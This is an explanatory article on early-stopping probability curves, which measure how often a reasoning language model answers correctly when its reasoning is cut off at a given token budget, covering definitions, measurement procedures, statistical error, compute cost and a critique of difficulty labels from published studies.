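# Early-stopping probability curves: how often a reasoning model is right when it is made to answer early

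## What is an early-stopping probability curve?

An early-stopping probability curve shows how often a language model answers a question correctly when an experimenter cuts its reasoning short and makes it answer. The horizontal axis is the number of reasoning tokens the model may write before the cut, and the vertical axis is the probability that its answer is right. Researchers draw these curves for single questions or average them over whole benchmarks. Much of the interest in them is practical, because whoever runs a reasoning model pays for every token of reasoning, and a good part of that text may add nothing to the answer. Researchers first used the method to test whether the written reasoning affects the answer at all.

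Tokens are the units of text that language models read and write, such as whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A model produces text one token at a time. Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure picks one, and the process repeats with that token added. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it commits to an answer, and those steps become part of the input for everything that follows. According to *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), this helps because each extra token brings extra computation and because the steps break a large problem into smaller ones.

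Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write out their reasoning at length before answering. The training rewards correct final answers. It also rewards adherence to an output format, as *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) describes. In that format, one marker opens a thinking block, another closes it, and the answer for the user follows. The text inside the block is the reasoning trace. It may run to a few hundred tokens on a school problem and, according to Bachmann and colleagues, regularly to 128,000 on difficult mathematics. Early stopping is possible because an experimenter can insert the closing marker anywhere in a trace, and the model, which has learned to answer after that marker, will usually answer. Experimenters need the reasoning text, so most of the evidence comes from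 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

One question can yield many different traces because the sampling step involves chance. A setting called the temperature controls how much. If the model gives token i the raw score z_i, then at temperature t the sampler picks that token with probability proportional to exp(z_i / t). As t approaches zero, the sampler always picks the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding, and the same question gives essentially the same trace every time. Experiments on reasoning traces commonly set t between 0.6 and 0.8, where the sampler sometimes picks a lower-scoring token. A single different word near the start can lead one trace to use algebra and another to use trial and error.

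### One trace, cut seven times

In a small example from *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, this word problem: Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. How old will Allen be in ten years? The total divides into 18 parts of nine years each, so Allen is 99 now and the correct answer is 109.

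Without interruption, the model reasoned for 1,060 tokens. To find out what it would have answered earlier, Dong, Qin and Shah took the question and the first part of the trace, closed the thinking block with the end marker, added the words "Final answer:" and let the model continue by greedy decoding. The closing text is the marker plus the added words, the budget is the number of reasoning tokens before it, and the forced answer is what the model writes after it. They made each cut on a copy and left the original trace unchanged, so the seven cuts below all belong to the same piece of reasoning.

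| Budget (reasoning tokens) | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

With no reasoning, the model gave Allen's present age, which is the result of skipping the last step. The forced answers were off by ten, ten, three and ten years before they were right, so they did not get steadily closer to the correct answer of 109.

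The settling point of a trace is the first position from which every later forced answer stays the same. In this trace it lies after 384 tokens and no later than 512, because the records have no cut in between. The forced answer did not change over the last 548 tokens, more than half of the trace. Settling early is common on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. In *Settle* (2026), which let Qwen3-4B reason for up to about 8,000 tokens, 87.8% of traces reached an early position after which every forced answer was correct. Among those traces, the median position was 21% of the way through.

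### From one trace to a probability

If we score a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, the seven forced answers are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. These scores come from one trace, and another trace for the same question might reach 109 by token 200, or never. Suppose an experimenter samples 100 traces for Allen's question, cuts each at 512 tokens, and gets the answer 109 from 64 of them. The estimated early-stopping probability at a 512-token budget is 0.64. Repeating the count at other budgets and joining the points gives the curve for this question.

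For the exact definition, fix a model, a question with correct answer a, and a closing text. Let R be a reasoning trace sampled from the model, and let A(b) be the forced answer after the first b tokens of R. The early-stopping probability at budget b is

p(b) = Pr[A(b) = a],

and the early-stopping probability curve is p(b) plotted against b. Chance enters this probability twice, once when the model samples the trace and again if it samples the answer after the cut. Write s(R, b) for the probability of a correct forced answer from one particular trace R. Then p(b) is the average of s(R, b) over all the traces the model might have written:

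p(b) = E[s(R, b)].

Greedy decoding of the answer, as in Allen's case, removes the second source of chance and leaves s at either 0 or 1.

Some studies measure s and others measure p. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, recorded one trace for each question and sampled eight answers at every cut along it. This estimates s(R, b) for the recorded trace. Drawing more answers would not give an estimate of p(b), because a different trace might have gone better or worse from the start. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) also follows a single trace and records a probability distribution over possible answers after each token. To get p(b) from these distributions, one averages the probability of the correct answer at position b over many traces.

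The definition also needs a rule for traces that end before the budget runs out. The usual rule is to keep the natural answer, the one the model gives when it ends its reasoning by itself. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) follow this rule in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, which tests seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Averaged over thousands of questions, accuracy was 53.4% with no reasoning, 65.5% at 500 tokens, 71.7% at 1,500 and 75.0% at 4,000, and it stayed close to 77% from 16,000 tokens to 64,000. The accuracy with no reasoning is the curve's floor, and the level at which the curve flattens out is its ceiling. About half of the rise from floor to ceiling came within the first 500 tokens.

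### Right if stopped, already finished, or right in the end

At a given budget, p(b) is easy to confuse with the probability that the model has already finished reasoning and given a correct natural answer, and with the probability that it will be correct if it continues. Allen's trace shows how the three differ. At 384 tokens, the forced answer was wrong and the model was far from finished, but it later reached the correct answer, 109. At 512 tokens, the forced answer was right, but the model continued reasoning for another 548 tokens.

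The share of traces that have finished with a correct answer can never exceed p(b), because under the rule for finished traces each of these also counts towards p(b). The gap between the two, which can be wide, consists of unfinished traces whose forced answer is right. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, ran the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on AMC23, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition. The model wrote a median of about 2,700 tokens, but when forced to answer early it could give the correct answer by a median of 830. An evaluator who cut off the output at 1,000 tokens and graded only the text written so far would miss most of these correct answers. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) avoids this problem by inserting a message containing the words "Time's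 Up!" slightly before the limit, which leaves the model room to conclude.

The probability of being correct after carrying on is a different sort of quantity. Bachmann and colleagues call it the potential of a partial trace, and estimate it by letting the model continue 128 times from the same point and counting the correct endings. For an individual trace it can rise and fall sharply. Averaged over all traces, though, it does not change with the budget at all. Imagine a model that gets some question right 70% of the time. Sample many traces, pause each after b tokens, and work out its chance of ending well. Some will stand at 95% and others at 10%, but the mean is 70% for every b, since pausing a trace and resuming it under the same settings does nothing to how it turns out. So p(b) can climb all the way from floor to ceiling while the average chance of eventual success stays flat. What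 p(b) tracks is how much of that eventual success is already available to a model that has to answer on the spot. (Bachmann and colleagues do prove that the potential rises on average, but only among traces that end correctly, and that selection produces the rise.)

A forced answer can therefore miss progress that has already happened. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, asked a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 takes three bits (110) and the other four digits take four bits each. The trace was at first heading for 20, the result of counting four bits for all five digits. In its thirteenth sentence, it switched to converting the number into decimal, which gives 419,430, a number that takes 19 bits. When the researchers let the model continue from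 each sentence 100 times, the share of correct endings jumped at sentence 13. Forcing an immediate answer did not show this jump and gave an accuracy of 0. The model had chosen a good method but had not yet carried it out, which helps only if the model is allowed to continue.

Ballon and colleagues measured the same gap on a larger scale, but across models. They took traces in which a weaker model had reached a wrong answer on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 graduate-level science questions, and gave part of each trace to a stronger model. Depending on the pair of models, a stronger model given the first fifth of a trace was right 20.8% to 34.1% of the time when it had to answer immediately, and 42.9% to 68.1% of the time when it could reason further first. The size of the gap depends on the task. In *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), which also passes partial traces between models, immediate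 answers on competition mathematics and logic puzzles stayed poor until late in the trace. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, models that could keep reasoning did well even when they were given none of another model's trace.

### Where the method came from

Cutting a model's reasoning short began as a way to test whether the stated reasoning leads to the answer or merely accompanies a conclusion fixed beforehand. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (July 2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues sampled 100 chains of thought per problem from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks, cut each chain after every sentence, and asked for the answer. The average chain had four sentences. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level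 science questions. They scored early answers by agreement with the answer after the full chain, whether or not that answer was correct, so a model that gave the same wrong answer throughout would score perfectly. An early-stopping probability curve instead measures how often the early answer is correct.

In December 2024, Fu and colleagues used early stopping to save tokens. Their system, Dynasor, interrupts the model at regular intervals, such as every 64 tokens, with the line "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and a prompt for the final answer. It records the reply, discards the interruption and resumes the original reasoning. Once successive replies agree, it ends the reasoning.

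A month later, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, which can shorten or lengthen a model's reasoning. To shorten it, the researchers append the end-of-thinking marker, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". To lengthen it, they suppress the marker when the model would otherwise stop and append "Wait" instead. They plotted benchmark accuracy against the number of thinking tokens for their 32-billion-parameter model, and such plots are now common. They resemble early-stopping probability curves but are not identical to them. The rightmost points on the *s1* plot for AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, come from traces that the researchers prolonged, whereas p(b) involves only cuts to traces that the model would have ended without intervention.

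There is no settled name for making a reasoning model answer early. Early answering, probing and budget forcing can all refer to this, and *ESTAR* (2026) calls it a forced early stop. This report takes its term from *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, in which Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026) recorded a vector of early-stopping probabilities for each question in a set of school mathematics problems.

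## How is a curve measured, step by step?

Brown and colleagues measured a separate curve for each question in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems, using a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 100 traces at a temperature of 0.7 and forced an answer after every 16 tokens, up to 256, so each curve has 16 points.

In general form, the procedure for one question has seven steps.

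1. Sample n traces and let each run until the model ends its reasoning. Store the tokens of every trace together with its natural answer.
2. Choose the checkpoints, which are the budgets at which to force an answer.
3. For each trace and each checkpoint b, copy the question and the first b tokens of the trace.
4. Add the closing text to the copy.
5. Let the model write a short answer, record it, and discard the copy.
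6. Extract the answer from the recorded text, compare it with the correct one, and score it 1 or 0.
7. At each checkpoint, average the scores of the n traces and plot the result.

Step 1 stores tokens because a tokenizer can split the same characters in more than one way. If an experimenter keeps only the text and converts the cut trace back into tokens, the model may receive a slightly different sequence from the one it wrote. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) avoids this in its main experiments by directly joining the stored tokens of the question, the cut trace and the closing text.

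Step 3 uses a copy because a forced answer left in the original trace would influence the reasoning that follows. By Brown and colleagues' last checkpoint, the trace would contain fifteen earlier announcements that the model had found the answer. The later points would then measure a model that had been repeatedly interrupted, and adding checkpoints would change the curve. An experiment in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, by Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), suggests how strong this influence can be. At 90 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter model's forced answer was correct, they inserted a remark into the reasoning calling that answer an error and proposing a wrong one. Only 32.2% of the answers forced immediately after the remark were correct. Early forced answers are often wrong, so leaving them in the trace could have a similar effect.

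### Closing texts and ways of reading the answer

Published studies follow the same outline but differ in the details.

| Study | Closing text | How they read the answer | Checkpoints | Traces per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", then an opened answer box | Generated text | Every 16 tokens to 256 | 100 |
| Dong and colleagues | End-of-thinking marker, then "Final answer:" | Generated text, at most 48 tokens | 14 budgets from 0 to 12,288 tokens | 1 |
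| Zhou and colleagues | End-of-thinking marker, then a request for a boxed answer | Generated text, at most 48 tokens | Every 512 tokens, usually to 4,096 | 1 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | End-of-thinking marker | Generated text, at most 20 tokens for a provisional answer (2,048 for code) | Positions that stopping methods select, plus random positions | 1 or 3 |
| Ballon and colleagues | For Qwen3, a sentence about limited time, then the marker | Probabilities of the option letters | Every 10% of the trace | 3 |
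| Carlon and colleagues | For Qwen3, the same sentence or the marker alone | Probabilities of the option letters, with generated answers of at most 16 tokens as a check | 0, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens | 1, 3 or 8 |

Brown and colleagues took their closing text from Dynasor. The text stays inside the thinking block, imitates the model's own reasoning, and ends by opening a LaTeX answer box, so the model will most likely continue with an answer. Inserting the end-of-thinking marker instead relies on the output format the model learned in training, where an answer follows the marker. Qwen3's developers suggest putting a sentence before the marker that begins "Considering the limited time by the user" and says the model will give its solution immediately. GPT-OSS models write their reasoning and their answer in separate channels, so an experimenter closes the reasoning channel and opens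 the answer channel without adding any words.

Ballon and colleagues repeated their measurements on three Qwen3 models with the bare marker and found the same overall pattern as with the full sentence. This suggests that the wording has little effect on averages for multiple-choice questions, although closing texts and answer formats can still distort particular results. The wording has to be the same at every checkpoint, or the effect of a change in wording could be mistaken for an effect of the budget.

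Generated answers need their own stopping rule because some models go on to explain their answer. Dong and colleagues stop generation at the first line break after some text has appeared. With this rule, the average answer length ranged from 4.3 to 11.0 tokens across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Without it, the average reached 42.6 tokens in one combination, under a 48-token cap. A cap that suits a number or a letter is too low for a computer program. In Nguyen and colleagues' coding tasks, the average answer was about 600 tokens, and in one of their examples the first 20 tokens contained only imports and function declarations.

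Scoring is simple for numbers and option letters. Mathematical expressions need an extra step to match equivalent forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Experimenters must also decide how to score text with no recognisable answer. Carlon and colleagues count it as wrong, so the accuracy they measure for generated answers depends partly on whether the model follows the format.

On multiple-choice questions, an experimenter can instead read the probabilities that the model assigns to the option letters as its next token after the closing text. Write r_y for the probability of letter y, and M for the sum of these probabilities over all the options. Then

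q_y = r_y / M

is the probability of option y given that the model answers with one of the letters. The forced answer is the letter with the highest q_y. This takes a single step of computation and always produces an answer, even if the model would rather have written something else. A low M reveals such cases, and Carlon and colleagues record it for that reason.

An experimenter can also average the probability of the correct letter instead of checking whether the most likely letter is correct, which gives a different curve. Suppose that in every trace the correct letter has a probability of 0.4 and three wrong letters have 0.2 each. Picking the most likely letter gives p(b) = 1, while averaging gives p(b) = 0.4, which is the expected accuracy if the letter is sampled from these probabilities. Both are valid early-stopping probabilities, the first for greedy answers and the second for sampled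 answers, but they do not belong on the same plot.

Reading the letters and generating text gave similar accuracy when Carlon and colleagues tried both on the same stored traces of Qwen3-14B, eight for each of 500 MMLU-Pro questions. Reading the letters gave an accuracy of 59.7% at 512 tokens and 72.1% at 2,048, while generated answers gave 59.1% and 70.9%. In Zhou and colleagues' mathematics experiments, switching between greedy and sampled answers changed accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

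Carlon and colleagues also tested the measuring procedure on reasoning they wrote themselves. They made 96 four-option items whose questions contained no information about the answer. In one version of the reasoning, a line stating the correct letter came at the start, and in the other it came between token 64 and token 512. At a budget of 64 tokens, forced answers were correct 100% of the time with the early version and 25% of the time with the late one, as expected from guessing. At 512 tokens, both reached 100%. A mistake in cutting the traces or reading the letters would probably have changed these results.

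### Token counts or percentages

Most studies place checkpoints at fixed numbers of tokens, which need not be evenly spaced. Dong and colleagues put seven of their 14 checkpoints within the first 1,024 tokens and spread the others up to 12,288. Wide spacing can hide brief changes between checkpoints, though it does not bias the measured points. Zhou and colleagues counted how many of 240 traces had a correct forced answer early on and a wrong one at the end. They found five when they checked every 1,024 or 512 tokens, and seven when they checked every 256.

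Ballon and colleagues cut each trace at percentages of its own length. For a trace of L tokens, the cut at d percent comes after dL/100 tokens, rounded up. This requires the completed trace, because L is unknown until the model finishes reasoning. The resulting curve can describe when answers emerge within a trace, but an operator cannot use it to decide where to stop a new one.

A percentage axis also hides differences in length. If one trace settles after 400 of its 1,000 tokens and another after 4,000 of 10,000, both settle at 40%, though the second used ten times as many tokens. Such differences are common. In Dong and colleagues' runs, Qwen3-32B wrote an average of 932 reasoning tokens on GSM8K and 4,943 on GPQA Diamond, so the halfway point of an average trace was at about 470 tokens on one benchmark and 2,470 on the other. With percentages, however, every trace contributes to every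 point, because no trace ends before its last checkpoint. Fixed token counts are also only roughly comparable between model families, since each family has its own tokenizer and may divide the same text into a different number of tokens.

### Traces that end before the budget

At a fixed budget, some traces have usually finished. Suppose 40 of 100 traces for one question finish within 512 tokens, and 36 of those give a correct natural answer. Forcing the 60 unfinished traces to answer gives 24 more correct answers. These 100 traces can produce four different scores.

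| Rule at 512 tokens | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the natural answers of finished traces | (36 + 24) / 100 | 0.60 |
| Drop finished traces | 24 / 60 | 0.40 |
| Count finished traces as wrong | 24 / 100 | 0.24 |
| Count unfinished traces as wrong | 36 / 100 | 0.36 |

For exact definitions, let L be the length of a trace and write

c(b) = Pr[L ≤ b and the natural answer is correct],

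u(b) = Pr[L > b and the forced answer is correct].

Keeping the natural answers of finished traces gives the early-stopping probability, p(b) = c(b) + u(b), which is the accuracy an operator would get by cutting every trace at b. Dropping finished traces gives survivor accuracy, u(b) / Pr[L > b], which describes only the traces still running. That group changes with the budget, so survivor accuracy can fall even if no trace's answer gets worse.

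Counting finished traces as wrong reduces p(b) to u(b). This part must approach zero at large budgets because no unfinished traces remain, so it is not a measure of accuracy on its own. The other part, c(b), is the right score when the operator accepts only answers completed by a strict deadline.

The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of model. Carlon and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B on 500 MMLU-Pro questions and cut the traces at 512 tokens, when 27.2% were still unfinished. Accuracy was 71.2% when natural answers were kept and 40.4% on the unfinished traces alone. These figures imply that c(b) was about 60% and u(b) about 11%.

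Keeping natural answers is also a problem if the model does much of its work after the thinking block. Dong and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, based on Llama, on GSM8K. Its reasoning traces averaged only 153 tokens, and it worked out the solution in the response that followed. Those responses were correct 79.0% of the time, compared with 66.0% for short answers forced at the end of the same traces. A curve that switches from forced to natural answers would rise at that point because of work that the budget does not count. Dong and colleagues therefore force a short answer at the end of finished traces too. For the two Qwen3 models they tested, the two kinds of answer differed in accuracy by at most 2.0 points on GSM8K, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro.

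Experimenters also have to cap the length of the traces they record, which can cut many of them off. When Zhou and colleagues ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model on harder MATH-500 problems, a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off 44% of traces, while a limit of 16,384 cut off 11%. With the lower limit, the last point on the curve is a poor estimate of the ceiling, because the model had not finished reasoning in almost half the traces.

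### How many traces are enough?

With one forced answer from each of n independent traces, the standard error of the estimated p(b) is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.05 with 100 traces and 0.18 with eight. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so an estimate of 0.50 is compatible with true values from about 0.40 to 0.60 with 100 traces, and from about 0.15 to 0.85 with eight. A single trace gives one right-or-wrong outcome at each budget, which provides very little information about p(b) for that question.

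One trace per question can still give a useful average over a benchmark, because the errors on different questions partly cancel. At 512 tokens, Qwen3-14B reached 60.0% on Carlon and colleagues' 500 MMLU-Pro questions (95% interval 55.8% to 64.4%) and 42.4% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond (35.8% to 49.5%). With intervals this wide, a difference of several percentage points between two separate sets of questions could be due to chance.

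Small differences can also depend on which traces the model happened to write. Dong and colleagues compared a learned stopping rule with a fixed budget, using one trace per question, and then sampled new traces for two of their comparisons. On GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, the learned rule saved 15.7 to 19.4 percentage points more tokens than the fixed budget in all three runs. On MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-8B, the result ranged from 5.2 points in favour of the fixed budget to 3.4 points in favour of the learned rule.

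Extra answers from the same trace reduce the error only up to a point. Let V be the variance between traces of s(R, b), the probability of a correct forced answer from one particular trace R, and let W be the average of s(1 − s), which measures the chance involved in drawing an answer from a fixed trace. With n traces and m answers from each, the variance of the estimate is

V/n + W/(nm).

Increasing m shrinks only the second term. Suppose half the traces have s = 0.9 and the other half have s = 0.1. Then p(b) = 0.5, V = 0.16 and W = 0.09. Eight answers from one trace give a standard error of 0.41, while one answer from each of eight traces gives 0.18. Even a million answers from a single trace would leave the error at 0.40.

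Nguyen and colleagues used repeated answers from a single trace to test whether correctness falls along that trace by more than random variation in the answers would produce. Some traces required as many as 512 answers.

### Errors that move together

The points on a curve are not independent, because they come from the same traces. If the sample contains unusually many traces that begin well, the estimates will be too high at several neighbouring budgets, so a curve that looks smooth may still be inaccurate.

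The same dependence makes comparisons between budgets more precise. Suppose that between two budgets, 10 of 100 traces change from wrong to right and two change from right to wrong, raising accuracy from 0.50 to 0.58. If the two figures came from separate sets of traces, the difference of 0.08 would have a standard error of 0.07 and could easily be due to chance. Because they come from the same traces, only the 12 that changed contribute to the difference, and its standard error is 0.034.

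Answers to the same question are also related, since an easy question tends to produce correct answers in all its traces. Treating every forced answer as independent would therefore make a benchmark average look far too certain. The usual remedy is to bootstrap over whole questions. The experimenter draws questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, until the new set is as large as the original, keeping all the traces and the complete curve for each question drawn. Recomputing the average curve for thousands of these sets shows how much it would vary with a different selection of questions. For a single question's curve, the experimenter resamples whole traces, each with all its checkpoints.

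Carlon and colleagues use 10,000 resamples for their main curves. In their experiment with eight traces per question, they resample the questions first and then the traces within each one, so the interval reflects variation in both. They also calculate bands that cover a whole curve at once, because the more points a curve has, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. When they tested a prompt that announced a 512-token limit, accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 2.0 points higher at that budget. The interval for that point alone was 0.4 to 3.7, and the whole-curve band at that point was 0.1 to 3.9.

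### What it costs

Curves for individual questions require a great many forced answers. Brown and colleagues' training set has 7,450 questions, and

7,450 questions × 100 traces × 16 checkpoints = 11,920,000 forced answers.

Assuming ten tokens per answer, the answers total about 119 million tokens. The 745,000 traces contain at most 191 million reasoning tokens within the range of the curve, so the answers would be the smaller part of what the model writes.

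Reading can take most of the compute, because the model has to process the question and all the reasoning up to the cut before it answers at each checkpoint. If it starts afresh each time, a 256-token trace with 16 evenly spaced checkpoints requires reading 16 + 32 + ... + 256 = 2,176 tokens of reasoning, 8.5 times the length of the trace. In general, K evenly spaced checkpoints multiply the reading by (K + 1)/2, so halving the spacing nearly doubles it.

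Most of this repetition is avoidable. As a model processes a token, it computes intermediate values that later tokens use, and serving software stores them in a key-value cache. The values for a token depend only on the text up to that token, so every forced answer can reuse those already computed for the original trace. Each forced answer then needs new computation only for the closing text and the answer itself. With this reuse, forcing an answer at every checkpoint added 0.8% to 7.2% to the number of tokens the models generated in Dong and colleagues' experiments.

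Allen's trace from the previous section shows what happens without it. The seven forced answers took four or five tokens each, just over 30 in total, but the seven cuts together contain 3,072 reasoning tokens. If a provider charges a quarter as much for input as for output, one of the price ratios Dong and colleagues consider, sending those tokens again costs as much as generating 768 new ones.

Token counts leave out the work of storing and moving the cache, a limitation Nguyen and colleagues note in their own figures. Dong and colleagues found that this overhead was small when they measured response times for Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor. Stopping rules that forced answers at up to 14 checkpoints took between 0.98 and 1.01 times as long per generated token as uninterrupted reasoning. Caching helps much less when the answers themselves are long. Sixteen forced answers of 600 tokens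 each would add 9,600 tokens to every trace in a coding benchmark, so Nguyen and colleagues left stopping methods that need complete provisional answers out of their main coding comparison.

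## How do the curves of easy, moderate and hard questions differ?

Brown and colleagues collected 11.9 million forced answers, enough to compare the curves of thousands of individual questions. They sorted the GSM8K questions by the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B at 256 tokens, the largest budget they measured. The top fifth of the training questions became the easy group, the bottom fifth the hard group, and the rest the medium group, which put the boundaries at early-stopping probabilities of 0.84 and 0.18. They applied the same boundaries to the test questions and averaged the curves within each group.

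| Group | p(256) | Training questions | Test questions | Average curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Above 0.84 | 1,506 | 271 | Rises sharply between 16 and 96 tokens, then levels off |
| Medium | 0.18 to 0.84 | 4,437 | 760 | Climbs gradually across the whole range |
| Hard | Below 0.18 | 1,507 | 263 | Stays near zero, with a slight rise at the last budgets |

On easy questions, the model needed fewer than 100 tokens (roughly 70 English words) to get most of the benefit of 256 tokens.

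Brown and colleagues also plotted how the probabilities were spread across questions at each budget. At the smallest budgets, almost all questions had probabilities near 0. At larger budgets, they report a cluster near 1, but the model still nearly always got some questions wrong, even at 256 tokens. They call these questions "hard/impossible".

A fifth of the training questions had a p(256) above 0.84, and a fifth had one below 0.18. These group boundaries are close to the 0.80 and 0.20 that would result if the values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. There may well be a peak near 1, but on about three fifths of the questions, the model was right in a fair share of its traces and wrong in a fair share at the same budget of 256.

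### What the labels guarantee

Brown and colleagues label each question easy, moderate or hard by the last point of its curve, at 256 tokens, and then average the curves in each group. The three averages therefore have to be far apart at that point. The easy average must be above 0.84 and the hard average below 0.18, whatever the questions are like.

Sorting questions this way can separate them even when they do not differ. If 7,450 copies of one question each had a true p(256) of 0.5 and 100 traces, the standard error of each estimate would be 0.05. The top fifth of the estimates would then lie above about 0.54 and the bottom fifth below about 0.46. Averaging the curves within the top, middle and bottom groups would give three separate lines. The lines would also be separate at earlier budgets, because the same traces supply every point.

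The standard error is about 0.04 near either boundary, so chance cannot explain boundaries as far apart as 0.18 and 0.84, and the GSM8K questions do differ in p(256). Chance mostly affects the labels of borderline questions. Labelling the questions with half of the traces and drawing the curves from the other half would remove this effect, but the averages would still separate at 256 tokens because the labels are based on p(256).

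Each question is labelled by the last point on its curve, so a question could stay near zero for 200 tokens, jump to 0.9 and still be labelled "easy". The easy average had levelled off by about 96 tokens, which the labelling did not guarantee. The flat hard average is less informative, because a curve that ends below 0.18 has to stay low throughout unless it rises and then falls. Still, the hard average was low enough to show that the model did not commonly have the right answers to these questions early on and then lose them.

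The close match between the training and test averages shows that the averages are not an accident of which questions were in the training set. Brown and colleagues say the match validates their categories, but two random samples from one pool of questions will give similar averages under almost any sorting rule. Sorting by accuracy at 64 tokens, for example, would probably have produced an equally good match. Showing that the groups capture difficulty would require a measure of difficulty that does not come from the curves.

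Brown and colleagues give one example question for each label, in a prompt they wrote for another model. The easy question is how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs two blue bolts and half as many white ones. In the medium one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses three for breakfast and four for muffins, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The hard question is how many metres James runs in total if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week.

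The hard example takes two multiplications (3 × 3 × 60 = 540), and the medium example takes two subtractions and a multiplication. If these labels reflect the measured curves, a problem can have a low p(256) without being long or complicated.

### Hard, or unfinished at 256 tokens?

A limit of 256 tokens is very short for this model. When Zhou, Rong and Lin ran it on harder MATH-500 problems, many traces were still unfinished at 4,096 tokens. On 110 traces that they set aside to test stopping rules, the model answered 77.3% correctly with the full 4,096-token limit and used an average of 2,808 tokens.

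The group boundaries allow a comparison between this result and GSM8K. If every question had the highest probability its group allowed at 256 tokens (1 for easy, 0.84 for medium and 0.18 for hard), the average over the training set would be 74%, so the true average cannot be higher. The model therefore did no better on school problems with 256 tokens than on competition problems with 16 times as many tokens. Many of the medium and hard questions would probably have moved into an easier group with a larger budget.

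A made-up example shows how much a short range can hide. Let the curve of every question follow the formula

p(b) = b² / (b² + h²),

where h is the budget at which the probability reaches 0.5. Three questions that differ only in h then give these values.

| h | p(16) | p(96) | p(256) | p(2,048) | Label at 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 | Easy |
| 180 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.99 | Medium |
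| 700 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.90 | Hard |

Up to 256 tokens, these curves match the descriptions of the three GSM8K averages. One rises early and levels off, one climbs throughout, and one stays near zero until the end. All three are the same curve stretched to different lengths, and all approach 1 with enough tokens. Brown and colleagues conclude that their categories capture "fundamentally different reasoning patterns", but the averages fit a single pattern at three speeds equally well. A question that the model could never solve would also be labelled "hard", and the first 256 tokens would not distinguish it from the question with h = 700.

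Larger budgets can separate the two cases. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) gave two small open-weight models four fresh attempts per problem at each of several token budgets. The problems came from MATH, the competition set from which MATH-500 is drawn, and were chosen to be of intermediate difficulty for these models. After the exclusion of problems that a model could solve almost from the start, 42 remained for Ministral-3 3B and 40 for Gemma-4 E4B. Ministral solved none at 1,024 tokens, 19% at 2,048, 45% at 4,096 and 79% at 8,192. Gemma solved between 10% and 12% at every budget.

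If problems were labeled by accuracy at 1,024 tokens, all of Ministral's and most of Gemma's would count as hard. Most of Ministral's only needed more tokens, while eight times as many tokens made almost no difference on Gemma's, although a still larger budget might have. The percentages are not values of p(b), because they come from separate attempts at each budget rather than cuts along one trace. Even so, a forced answer can also be wrong because the model had too few tokens or because it lacked the ability to solve the problem.

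Another way to label questions is by how soon the model can answer them. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines a question's difficulty for a model as the length of the shortest opening part of a trace from which the model answers correctly. This would separate a question that needs 700 tokens from one that the model never gets right, provided the traces are long enough. The labels would still be circular because they come from forced answers, so questions with low difficulty are bound to have curves that rise early.

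### Longer ranges and other benchmarks

Much of the rise in accuracy can come after 256 tokens, the largest budget in the GSM8K experiment. Carlon and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on 500 MMLU-Pro questions, without grouping them by difficulty. Accuracy was 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048, 76.6% at 8,192 and 76.8% with complete traces. Only 36% of the total rise came in the first 512 tokens.

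Where a curve levels off also depends on how much the model usually writes. The two GPT-OSS models that Carlon and colleagues tested produce shorter traces than Qwen3-14B, and their accuracy levelled off by 2,048 tokens while Qwen's was still rising. At 8,192 tokens on GPQA Diamond, 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's traces were unfinished, compared with 9.1% for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. The curve for a group of questions can therefore level off later for one model than for another because that model writes longer traces, even if both end up equally accurate.

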